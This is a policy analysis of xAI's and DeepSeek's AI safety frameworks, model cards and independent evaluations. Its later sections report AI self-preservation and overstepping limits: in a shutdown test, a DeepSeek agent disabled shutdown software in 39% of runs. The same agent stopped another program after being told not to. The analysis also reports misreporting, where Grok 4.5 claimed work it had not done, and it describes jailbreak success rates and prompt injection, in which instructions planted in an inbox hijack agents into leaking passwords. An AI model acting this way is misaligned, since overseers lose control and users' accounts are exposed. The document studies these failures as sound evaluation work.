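### June 2026 and the European code

The version that took effect on June 30, 2026 has a different structure, taken mostly from the European Union. The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and they can meet those duties by following a voluntary code of practice. In July 2025 xAI announced that it would sign only the code's chapter on safety and security, and it criticized the copyright rules in particular. The EU's power to fine these developers was due to begin on August 2, 2026, about a month after the new framework took effect.

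xAI's wording clearly draws on the code. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, the code's rule for identifying risks is that developers compile a list by a set procedure and analyse the nature and sources of each risk. xAI now describes the same steps, and credits the code in footnotes for its four risk areas. The new area is harmful manipulation, meaning misuse of a highly manipulative model in ways that could do large-scale harm.

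For each risk, xAI commits to gathering information that does not depend on the model, testing the model, working out how harm could occur, estimating its likelihood and severity, and continuing to monitor after release. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin.

The next rule is firmer than anything in the earlier versions. xAI "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it finds the risks acceptable, and its tests are a precondition for public release. xAI has removed the clause that allowed benefits to outweigh a benchmark result and the exception for information that anyone could find by searching the internet.

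The text mentions thresholds and "risk tiers" but gives no figures for the thresholds, does not say what the tiers are, and names no benchmark. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The sections on risk do not explain why xAI dropped the two limits.

| Clause | February 2025 drafts | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Only those not yet in development | Current models | Current models | Frontier models |
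| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | Benchmark limits left blank, with examples | Must answer fewer than 1 in 20 | Must answer fewer than 1 in 20 | No figure |
| Dishonesty on MASK | Blank, with under 50% as the example | Under 1 in 2 | Under 1 in 2 | No figure; no mention of MASK |
| Benefits may outweigh a bad benchmark result | Yes | Yes | Yes | No such clause |
| Size of harm in focus | Over 100 deaths or $1bn | Over 100 deaths or $1bn | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn | No figure |
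| Harmful manipulation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Anonymous staff reports without retaliation | Promised | Promised | Promised | No promise |
| Thieves that security should stop | Non-state groups | Non-state groups | Non-state groups | Insiders and state-backed groups as well |

There is a reasonable case for relying on judgement rather than fixed numbers. Benchmarks go out of date quickly. For example, models had already passed the 15% virology figure when xAI published it. A lab can also meet a fixed figure by training a model for the test. And the limit of 1 in 2 on MASK was so lax that dropping it makes little difference.

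Losing the limit of 1 in 20 matters more, because it dealt directly with whether the safeguards worked. Employees may make the judgement at xAI, but nobody outside Musk's control can reject it, as a strong board could at another lab. Without a figure, outsiders also cannot show that the judgement was wrong.

California's law does not clearly forbid this, since it requires developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds but not to give a number. The European code is stricter because it requires developers to define measurable tiers of risk, but it lets them send the full framework to the EU's AI Office and publish only a summary. xAI may therefore have given regulators figures that it has not published. xAI had also promised at Seoul to set out the thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to be open about them unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial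 secrets. The public text of June 2026 does not set out those thresholds.

xAI also changed what triggers its stronger safeguards. In 2025 they applied to any request that posed a foreseeable risk of large-scale violence. In June 2026 they apply to prompts that "demonstrate intent" to develop or use weapons of mass destruction, along with requests to help make chemical warfare agents. A person who hides the purpose of a question would have had more trouble with the older wording, provided that the safeguards followed it.

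The June text is more candid about computer security. In both 2025 texts that were in force, xAI relied on outside assessments that put its models below a human professional at hacking, and it applied only its basic policy of refusing criminal requests. It now accepts that frontier models can give attackers meaningful help, and it lists filters, monitoring and extra training against jailbreaks. For its own protection, xAI commits to a documented "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers it defends against. The framework does not include that document or xAI's risk scenarios.

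The promise that staff could report breaches of the framework anonymously, without retaliation, is missing. "Employee escalation" remains on a list of ways xAI may learn of an incident, and anonymous channels appear only as one option for gathering information after a release. xAI's employees still have some protection, because California's act requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and forbids them to punish staff who raise serious risks, but employees would no longer learn this from the framework.

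### The model cards of 2026

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, follows the framework's layout. It reports on malicious use and loss of control, then on dangerous abilities, including manipulation, which xAI tested for nearly three months before its framework covered it.

The model cards published after the June framework are a harder test of whether xAI follows its written rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 launched on July 8, but SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated July 14. California's act requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Unless xAI had published that information elsewhere by July 8, the report was six days late.

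SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported the next launch on August 12. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) criticized xAI for shipping a second model in a row without a model card. The Grok 4.6 card has the launch date on it, so either Forkast missed it or xAI posted it after that date.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry falls below the safety thresholds defined in the framework. Readers cannot check this claim because the June framework defines no such thresholds. The 2025 texts set limits on answering restricted questions and on lying, but not on what a model knows. The only numerical limits on knowledge that xAI has published were examples in the February drafts.

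Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the draft's example limit was 15%. It scored 90.0% on the biology part of a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for weapons, where the example limit was 65%. The comparison is partly unfair to xAI, which ran these tests with its production safeguards off to measure the model's full ability, while the draft's limits were probably for a model with safeguards on. Still, if 67.4% is below xAI's threshold, the company should be able to state the threshold.

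The card's results on refusals are better evidence that the safeguards work. Grok 4.6 refused every question in two internal sets of dangerous questions, one on biology and one on chemistry. Grok 4.5 had failed to refuse 2.1% of the biology questions and 3.3% of the chemistry ones. Both models would have met the old limit of 1 in 20 if the questions were similar, but it is unclear from the cards whether they were. A separate set contains questions that are not malicious but whose answers could help someone make a biological weapon. Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of the most serious of these. That test apparently ran without the production filters, and xAI gives no figure with them on.

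The cards still report MASK, but with a different method of scoring. xAI reports 0.67% dishonesty for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6 on MASK-Rectified, its name for a version that no longer counts a false answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. In the tour company example, a model that plainly treated the press officer as a role would no longer be counted as dishonest. There is a good argument for the change, since acting is not lying, but much of MASK's pressure to lie comes from such roles. The new figures therefore cannot be compared with the 71.9% of Grok Code Fast 1. xAI gives no scores on the original method for these models, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall came from the change in scoring.

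The score was a condition for release in the 2025 frameworks, but the Grok 4.5 card, dated two weeks after the June text took effect, describes it as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". A future model with a rate of 70% would therefore no longer break any published rule.

xAI deserves some credit for publishing results that got worse. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, the dishonesty rate rose, as did the rate of failures on questions about self-harm, from 0.50% to 0.84%. On one set of jailbreaks the share of successful attacks rose from 1.5% to 3.9%, although on xAI's main set it fell from 0.73% to 0.04%. The card for Grok 4.6 also lists the corrections that xAI made five days after the launch, including one to the MASK result.

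Other corrections raise doubts about how carefully xAI prepares these documents. In the first edition of the Grok 4.5 card, xAI said it had measured dangerous knowledge with safeguards on. The revised edition of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated July 20, gives the same scores but says the safeguards were off. The difference matters because a score of 90.9% on weapons-related biology with safeguards on would mean that they blocked very little. The revision also changes Grok 4.5's score on a web-search test from 85.3% to 38.4%. The 38.4% is probably a copying error, since it matches the model's score on an unrelated test in the same document and the card for Grok 4.6 went back to 85.3%.

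The cards have had little outside checking. xAI gave third-party evaluators a version of Grok 4.6 without restrictions and reports that they confirmed its results on hacking ability, but it does not name the evaluators or publish their findings.

The cards report least on loss of control. In June xAI committed to behavioural tests and simulated deployments in closed environments, but for Grok 4.6 it reports only how often the model lies under pressure and how often it gives up a correct answer to please a user. The Grok 4.5 card also includes a test of whether the model claims to have done work it has not done, in which 84% of the model's reports were fully true. Neither card includes a test of whether the model would sabotage a task or hide its actions from the people supervising it.

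xAI already uses these models in ways that make such tests relevant. It set an early version of Grok 4.6 the task of speeding up the software that runs it. In five hours the model tried 297 changes and submitted seven, and three of them now run in the system that serves Grok's users. The gain was small, between 1.5% and 3.1% depending on the stage of processing. In December xAI had undertaken to review risks such as evasion of oversight before it used a model widely in-house. The card describes the speed-up as a test of "autonomous AI-development acceleration" and reports no such review.

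## What DeepSeek says about safety without a published framework

DeepSeek published its first safety framework on December 3, 2026, about three years after Liang founded the company, but the public can read only a summary of it. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had found that DeepSeek had no framework and urged it to publish one, along with an account of who makes its safety decisions. For most of the company's history, the public had to piece together how it handled severe risks from scattered papers and press reports.

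### What DeepSeek disclosed before December 2026

DeepSeek's best-known safety results concern R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1, to which DeepSeek had added a safety evaluation. The company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It gave R1 a higher rating when the model was combined with the filters used in DeepSeek's own service.

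DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and the higher rating does not apply to downloaded copies of R1, because the filters run on DeepSeek's servers. Benchmarks of this kind also mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and give little evidence of how much it could help a capable person build a weapon once it stopped refusing.

The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* cited one unnamed person who said that DeepSeek had run internal tests for the severe dangers that come with the most capable models. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, could not find out what the tests covered or when DeepSeek ran them. The company has not published the results.

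DeepSeek's published statements about safety were more general. In a September 2025 document, it claimed that it "has always prioritised AI security", as Chow reported in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*, and warned users about misuse and false answers. It also disclosed little about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which scores the company item by item, gave it no points for explaining how it acquires its data.

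In its description of how it builds its models, DeepSeek committed to releasing all their weights under the MIT License, which lets people use, change and sell the software for any purpose as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence therefore gives DeepSeek no grounds to act against someone who uses a downloaded model dangerously.

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 and said the model was only slightly behind the best American ones. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the company did not appear to have tested the model's safety before release. DeepSeek could have run tests without publishing them, and no outsider could tell whether it had.

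Capacity, a trade publication, reported that in a rare public remark in 2025, a DeepSeek representative predicted significant job losses within five to ten years. The representative also said that over ten to twenty years "the risks to human society could be considerable".

### What Chinese rules required

Chinese law did not require DeepSeek to publish more than this. China's binding rules on AI deal mainly with what publicly available services tell their users. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to keep forbidden content out of its answers. If a service could sway public opinion, the company must also put it through a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

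The regulator checks what models say. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules* (Jackson, 2025) cites a report that officials questioned models about sensitive political topics and Xi Jinping to ensure that they "embody core socialist values". DeepSeek seems to take this duty seriously, since an American report also cited there found that it suppressed more than 85% of responses on human rights, democracy, Taiwan and Hong Kong.

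Companies must also label what their models produce. According to Android Headlines, DeepSeek's platform uses both visible or audible marks, such as a line of text or a spoken notice, and technical markers hidden in the output.

None of these duties requires a lab to find out whether its model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, or whether it would resist being shut down. They also do little to control weights that a company publishes abroad. According to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), Chinese companies regarded such releases as research tools and a way to catch up with American rivals.

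Official guidance does cover severe risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the internet regulator released in September 2025. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the abuse of open-source models, and loss of control. Sheehan and Singer stress that it isn't binding but think it may foreshadow technical standards and possibly regulation. According to the Bulgarian report, a third version, from September 2026, was the first to warn that the most capable models could get round their safeguards and resist shutdown.

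In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). The signatories promised to have testers attack their models to look for severe threats, to be open about what their most capable models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for keeping those models secure. Singer found the wording close to that of the Seoul commitments, which only one Chinese company, Zhipu, signed at the summit.

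DeepSeek broke the promise to look for severe threats if it released V3.2 without testing it, and fell short on openness if it tested the model but withheld the results. The promise is voluntary, so it gives no one the power to act in either case.

### Custom, a small staff or indifference

DeepSeek's defenders can point out, with fairly good evidence, that Chinese labs seldom publish this kind of information. The Bulgarian report cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. Many of the 857 are probably minor variants that nobody would test separately, so that share may understate how much the companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute's review found that Alibaba's cloud business and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had no published framework either,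 although Z.ai had promised one at Seoul.

Chang and Hsiao say companies keep their findings confidential because Beijing is cautious about AI risks. If a Chinese company announces that its model could help with a cyberattack, it gives its regulator a reason to step in, and no rule requires the company to say anything.

Staff size is a weaker explanation for DeepSeek's limited safety disclosure. DeepSeek is much smaller than the big American labs, and people who write safety reports are not building models. But it boasts of publishing comprehensive technical reports on every model, and it evaluated R1's safety for *Nature*. The main difference between R1 and V3.2 may be that the journal's reviewers could hold up the R1 paper, while nobody had that power over V3.2. This is only one case, but it suggests that DeepSeek can disclose more when it has to satisfy someone who can refuse, which the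 investors who joined in June 2026 cannot do.

Indifference to safety is harder to rule out. Custom can explain why a lab keeps its test results private but not why it would fail to test, and outsiders can't tell the two apart. Liang told his investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. That does not suggest safety research ranked high, though he may have been warning them not to expect quick profits.

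### Why open weights change the question

A lab that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse, ban users and fix faults for everyone at once. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for the copies that people run themselves. The only safeguard left in those copies is the lab's safety training, which mainly teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with enough computing power can train the model further, on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing.

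The lab also can't recall a release. If researchers discover a week after launch that a model gives accurate advice on making a nerve agent, a closed lab can block those answers the same day. A lab that has published the weights can release a corrected version, but the people it most needs to stop will keep the old one. The Chinese standards body behind the governance framework also warned, in a passage quoted by tech360.tv, that open-sourcing these models "will widen their impact and complicate repairs" and make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones.

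Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained R1 to meet Chinese content standards, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. Jackson reports that the new version blocked nearly all of 14 common kinds of threat but stopped only a little over 40% of jailbreaks. Its scores on several capability benchmarks stayed within 1% of the original's. Huawei used its access to the model to add refusals, and others could use the same access to remove them.

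Liang's case for openness has little to do with safety. In his July 2024 interview with 36Kr, he argued that a closed model gives only a temporary lead because rivals catch up, and that a company's lasting advantage is its people and the know-how they accumulate. In his view, publishing loses a company little and helps it attract researchers, who take pride in seeing others build on their work. He called open source more a cultural act than a commercial one.

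DeepSeek has since added arguments that do bear on safety. It holds that open weights help academic research and economic innovation, increase transparency and strengthen society's defences, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The transparency argument has merit. Li Xiaojian, who runs the Beijing testing company Fangcun AI, argues in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that researchers can examine open-weight models more thoroughly than closed ones, whose internal workings they seldom see. But Fangcun ran its own recent tests of a DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's public online interface, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, as it could have done with a closed model.

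The greater weakness is that outsiders can study the weights only after the lab has published them, when any dangerous ability they find is already publicly available. Their findings can make the next model safer but not the one they studied. A lab could get much of the benefit of outside study by giving selected researchers the weights before release.

The argument about defence depends on the kind of attack. Software companies can use a strong open model to find and fix flaws in their own code, and a fix can reach millions of machines within days. Defence against a new pathogen takes far longer because someone has to develop, test and produce a vaccine, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. Openness is therefore easier to justify for hacking ability than for biology, although many organisations are slow to install software fixes.

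In China, investors don't seem to have kept AI labs from releasing open weights. Webster (2026) lists Z.ai and Moonshot, which depend far more on outside money than DeepSeek does, alongside DeepSeek among the makers of models that customers can run themselves. Investors might be expected to oppose open weights because a company that gives its model away has less to sell. If they insisted on a closed model for the sake of revenue, they would also reduce the risk of misuse.

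Government policy probably matters more. In July 2026 Xi Jinping urged his audience at an AI conference to "encourage open source and openness" (quoted by Webster). Meinhardt and Nong (2025) conclude in *Beyond DeepSeek* that state support has contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models but is not guaranteed to continue.

### The policy of December 2026

DeepSeek's new policy is mainly an attempt to keep publishing model weights without publishing dangerous ones. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four areas as xAI's June framework and the European code. DeepSeek also uses the European term "systemic risks". The full policy is an internal document, according to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻.

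DeepSeek assesses a model separately for release as open weights and for use through its website or API. For open weights, it compares the model with existing ones and rates it at one of three levels in each risk area, such as hacking or manipulation.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety tests |
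| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards, approval by its ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers releasing in stages |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | No publication unless the analysis finds a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines and DeepSeek documents it internally |

According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek can suspend a release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The last option has precedent, as the Bulgarian report mentions that Alibaba and Tencent had already released advanced models with weakened hacking skills.

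Suppose, for example, that the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is at L2, so it needs the red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, the unchanged DeepSeek model drops to L1 and needs only the ordinary tests. A DeepSeek model that scores 85 is at L3 only until a closed model scores higher.

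The reasoning is sensible, since withholding the model that scores 70 protects few people if attackers can already download a better one. But if every developer of open models reasoned this way, the most careless of them would set the standard for the rest. A fixed limit would prevent this, and the red lines are presumably meant to be one. According to press reports of the policy, though, DeepSeek has to check a model against them only from L2 upwards.

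The red lines are also vague. The Bulgarian report quotes DeepSeek as basing them mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still taking shape, and none of the press accounts gives a figure. Outsiders can't see the margin of safety either, because DeepSeek records it internally. They can estimate a model's level from public benchmarks, though. If DeepSeek published the weights of a model that beat every closed rival at hacking, outsiders would know that the strictest rule applied. They can't make a similar estimate for xAI, because its June framework doesn't reveal its risk tiers.

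DeepSeek tests its models' abilities and tendencies, and how well its safeguards work. As 刘 explains, it argues that a model able to deceive people is different from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is reasonable for a model that stays on DeepSeek's servers. With open weights, other people can train the inclination in, so ability alone is the better guide to the danger.

DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish without the filters that surround its online service, which is a clear improvement on rating a model together with its filters. But the refusals trained into the model may still be in place during these tests, and a determined user can remove those too. To measure what the model could do for such a user, DeepSeek would need to train the refusals away first. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes the tests at L2 as free of "guardrails", which could mean the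 filters or the trained refusals.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from DeepSeek's management and from its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and they can invite outside experts. The committee gives staff a formal place to argue for delaying a release, but these staff are not independent, because they all work for a company that Liang controls.

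刘 doubts whether AI companies will follow rules they wrote for themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Commercial pressure may be the smaller danger at DeepSeek, since investors have so little hold over Liang. The policy would be hardest for him to follow if DeepSeek built a model that matched the best closed ones. He would then have achieved what he says he wants, and his own employees would have to tell him not to publish it.

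## What outside tests of Grok and DeepSeek models found

Everyone who decides whether a Grok or DeepSeek model is safe to release works for the founder who wants to release it. Outsiders can check their judgement by testing the models. This is easy with DeepSeek because anyone can download its models. Testers in the United States and China have published detailed figures on them. To test Grok, outsiders need either the product xAI sells or special access from xAI.

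### The American evaluation of September 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. On September 30, 2025, it released a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the comparison. The DeepSeek models were R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. The American ones were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

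Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights on its own machines. The results therefore describe the downloadable models, without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service. OpenAI and Anthropic offer GPT-5 and Opus 4 only as hosted services, which may have filters around them, so the comparison is a little harsh on DeepSeek.

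Testers sent the models overtly malicious requests along with a common jailbreak. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of the requests, while the American reference models responded to 8%.

CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as an email account or a web browser. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it will read. For example, an agent asked to summarise an inbox might read a message with an order to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details. Attackers got V3.1 to send fraudulent emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity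 raises concerns*. R1 tried to leak the one-time codes that protect accounts in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models, according to Ticong.

CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI dominates. CAISI also announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but Cybernews pointed out that it had compared V3.1 only with the much smaller GPT-5-mini.

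Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, found that CAISI's scores for DeepSeek were close to DeepSeek's own on three knowledge tests but off by a wide margin on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. CAISI has since acknowledged that its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', which it attributes to differences in set-up. This affects American models too, so the absolute scores are less reliable than the ranking.

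These objections concern ability and cost. The safety results are harder to dismiss, because testers outside the US government had already reported something similar. In January 2025, soon after R1 came out, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested it with 50 common jailbreak prompts. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reports that R1 blocked none of them, while OpenAI's o1-preview failed on 26%. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* adds that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 36%.

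Fifty prompts is a small sample, but if R1 had been able to block even one such prompt in ten, it would have had only about a 0.5% chance of failing all 50. The difference between the two American models, 13 failures against 18, could easily be due to chance. Cisco sells security products and benefits when customers worry about AI, though a count of 50 out of 50 leaves little room for biased scoring. DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Dyos asked for comment.

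### Too few staff, or too little interest

Cisco's researchers suspected that R1's low training budget had made the model less safe. If so, DeepSeek may have been willing to make R1 safer but lacked the money or staff.

The low cost of the Cisco test counts against this explanation. The researchers spent less than $50, Capacity Media reported, so DeepSeek could have found the weakness cheaply before release. Fixing it would have cost much more, since the lab would have had to collect attacks, train the model to withstand them, and check that it was still useful for harmless questions.

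DeepSeek had also trained its models to follow the Chinese government's line on politics. CAISI found that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI ran the model weights directly, so this behaviour came from the models and not from a filter. DeepSeek evidently had the staff to shape its models' answers where Chinese law required it.

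But its political safeguards were weak too. According to Dyos, R1 avoided a direct question about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square but gave an accurate reply to a user who asked in a slightly different way. A lab that could not make its model reliably refuse the topics its own regulator checks may well have lacked the skill or the time to do better on weapons and hacking. The evidence from 2025 fits a small lab that did the minimum on every kind of safeguard at least as well as it fits one that cared about politics and ignored danger.

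### How far V4 Pro trails the frontier

Weak safeguards do more harm on a more capable model. In April 2026, CAISI tested V4 Pro, DeepSeek's new open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI, 2026). It estimated that the model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 and lagged behind the frontier by about eight months. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated.

CAISI combined the benchmarks into one figure using a method from school examinations. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the model's chance of solving the task depends only on the difference between them. CAISI finds the scores that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That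 460-point lead makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times higher, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| Software | PortBench (not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
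| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| All fields | Ability score | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

The results in DeepSeek's own technical report were more favorable, putting V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. The table shows how both assessments could have been made in good faith. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on one science test and one mathematics test, and came close on the public software test. It fell far behind on hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench, a test that CAISI built and keeps private. DeepSeek had not reported results on any of those three.

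CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which helps guard against bias. Its private tests also help because a lab can't train on their questions, even by accident. The hacking figure is weaker because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks, and that one benchmark makes up a fifth of V4 Pro's overall score. The size of the gap also depends on the choice of five fields and their equal weights. A tester who cared mainly about mathematics would put V4 Pro much closer to the leading models.

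In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) read CAISI's chart as showing that open models were falling further behind over time. CAISI described a gap of roughly eight months. It also reversed its 2025 verdict on cost, finding V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. That finding makes it unlikely that CAISI set out only to make DeepSeek look bad.

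CAISI evaluated V4 Pro's capability and cost, which showed readers how useful the model would be to an attacker. It did not report on the model's safeguards, so readers could not tell how readily the model would help with an attack.

### Safeguards on V4 Pro and rival open models

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official interface. In *Security Stress Test*, they report that the model refused every harmful request they made directly, but that its safeguards failed almost completely under deliberate attack.

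In July, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from DeepSeek's Chinese rival Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared it with models including DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. This is a fairer test of DeepSeek than the 2025 one because all three labs publish their weights, and CAISI ran their models on its own servers without adding filters.

GLM-5.2 did better than the other Chinese models. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than they did, but much more often than American models with their filters on. To test for hijacking, CAISI used a simulated office in which agents handled email, calendars and documents, and it picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model. None of the 31 succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model also held out longer than the other open models against attacks that CAISI's software devised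 specially for it, but not as long as the American closed ones. However, it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software.

Z.ai's result weakens the defence that DeepSeek is short of staff, because Z.ai earned only $105 million in 2025 and also gives its models away. The result is not good evidence that investors improve safety, even though Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Moonshot also depends heavily on outside money, and GLM-5.2 outdid its model too. GLM-5.2 was also about two months newer than DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which is a long time in this field.

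CAISI warned that its tests show only the minimum an attacker could get from an open-weight model, since people can strip out its refusals. Better refusals mainly stop those who lack the skill or patience to do that. Defences against hijacking are less likely to be removed, because the victim is the person running the agent, who wants to keep them. A hospital or bank that builds on a DeepSeek model is protected from hijacking only by the defences DeepSeek trained into the model and any the hospital or bank adds.

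A weaker model can be more useful to a criminal if it is easier to jailbreak, so DeepSeek's lag in capability may be less reassuring than some people think. Suppose V4 Pro gave in to jailbreaks as often as R1-0528 did in 2025, and GPT-5.5 as rarely as the American models did then. An attacker who took the hacking challenges in the table to V4 Pro would get 94% of 32%, or about 30%, of them solved, compared with 8% of 71%, or about 6%, with GPT-5.5. This rough calculation is only an illustration, because the figures come from different tests and an attacker can try more than once.

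The risk that a release adds also depends on what people could already download. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro could solve 32% of the hacking challenges. GLM-5.2, released in June, solved 39%, so attackers then had little reason to prefer V4 Pro. But in April, V4 Pro may well have been the best open model. If so, it would have fallen in the middle of the three levels in DeepSeek's December policy.

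### A Chinese test of whether DeepSeek's model accepts shutdown

Fangcun AI, a Chinese tester whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's most recent model, V4.1 Flash-1017, as an agent in October 2026. The Straits Times reported that the model behaved more safely than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones that involved blackmail and access to dangerous tools. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that it approached or matched leading closed models in some areas.

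To test for loss of control, Fangcun warned the model that it was about to be shut down. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of these tests, but in 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

The difference suggests that the model was trying to finish its task, not to preserve itself, since one clear instruction nearly always changed its behaviour. The researchers similarly wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". This is still a serious fault in an agent, because operators can forget to give an instruction and the model did not always obey the ones it had. In a long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory after testers had told it not to interfere.

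Fangcun cautioned that the model often appeared to realise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. Any error is therefore more likely to make the results look too good than too bad. The group says it took no money, free computing or private access from DeepSeek, which did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Li Xiaojian of Fangcun told Global Times that his group had not found problems specific to DeepSeek and wanted to draw attention to faults that large models share. Fangcun, as a Chinese company, has reasons to be polite about a national champion, but American tests of closed models support his general point. In 2026, OpenAI's own agents escaped their test environments and broke into another company's systems.

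### Grok and the teenage accounts

CAISI's 2025 comparison did not include Grok among its four American models, as Hansen, a reporter for the technology publication MeriTalk, pointed out. So readers can't use it to compare xAI with DeepSeek.

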